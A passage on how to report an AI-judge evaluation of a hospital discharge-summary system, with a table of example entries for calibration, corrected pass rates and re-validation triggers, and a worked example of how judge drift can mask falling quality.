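A reader can judge what a result supports only if the report contains enough detail to check it. For the discharge-summary system, the entries might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Judge version | Exact model name and version, supplier, dates of use and settings |
| Prompt | Full text with the rubric, the parts of the record supplied, and the treatment of unusable replies |
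| Runs | 400 patients, one first draft each, one verdict per draft |
| Calibration set | 200 random drafts from current patients, labelled by two clinicians who hadn't seen the verdicts; judge passed 144 of 160 valid drafts and failed 28 of 40 invalid ones |
| Corrected rate | 80% ± 4.9 points with PPI++, from a raw pass rate of 78%; 74% to 86% depending on how strict the clinicians are |
| Serious errors | 12 medication errors in the 200 drafts that clinicians read (6%, 95% interval 3% to 10%) |
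| Trigger for re-validation | Any change to the system, judge, prompt or type of patient; a shift of more than six points in the weekly pass rate; otherwise every six months |

The hospital should write down the trigger before deployment, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad week. It also needs the fixed date because the pass rate can stay steady if the summaries get worse while the judge becomes more lenient. Suppose the judge consistently passes 90% of valid summaries. If the share of valid summaries fell from 80% to 70% while the judge began to pass 50% of invalid summaries instead of 30%, the raw pass rate would still be 78%.
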